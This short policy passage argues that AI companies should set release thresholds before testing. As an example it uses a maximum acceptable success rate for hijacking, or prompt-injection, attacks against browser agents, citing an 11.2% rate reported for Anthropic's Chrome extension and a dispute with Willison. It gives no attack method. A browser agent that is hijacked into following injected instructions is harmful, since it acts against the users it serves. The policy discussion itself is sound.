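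AI safety policies also have companies decide before testing what result would stop a release, and this would help with hijacking. For a browser agent, a company could set a maximum success rate for skilled, adaptive attackers. Anthropic and Willison disagreed about whether the 11.2% rate for its Chrome extension was acceptable. If Anthropic had published a limit in advance, outsiders could have challenged it before the product was ready to launch, though this would not have settled who was right.
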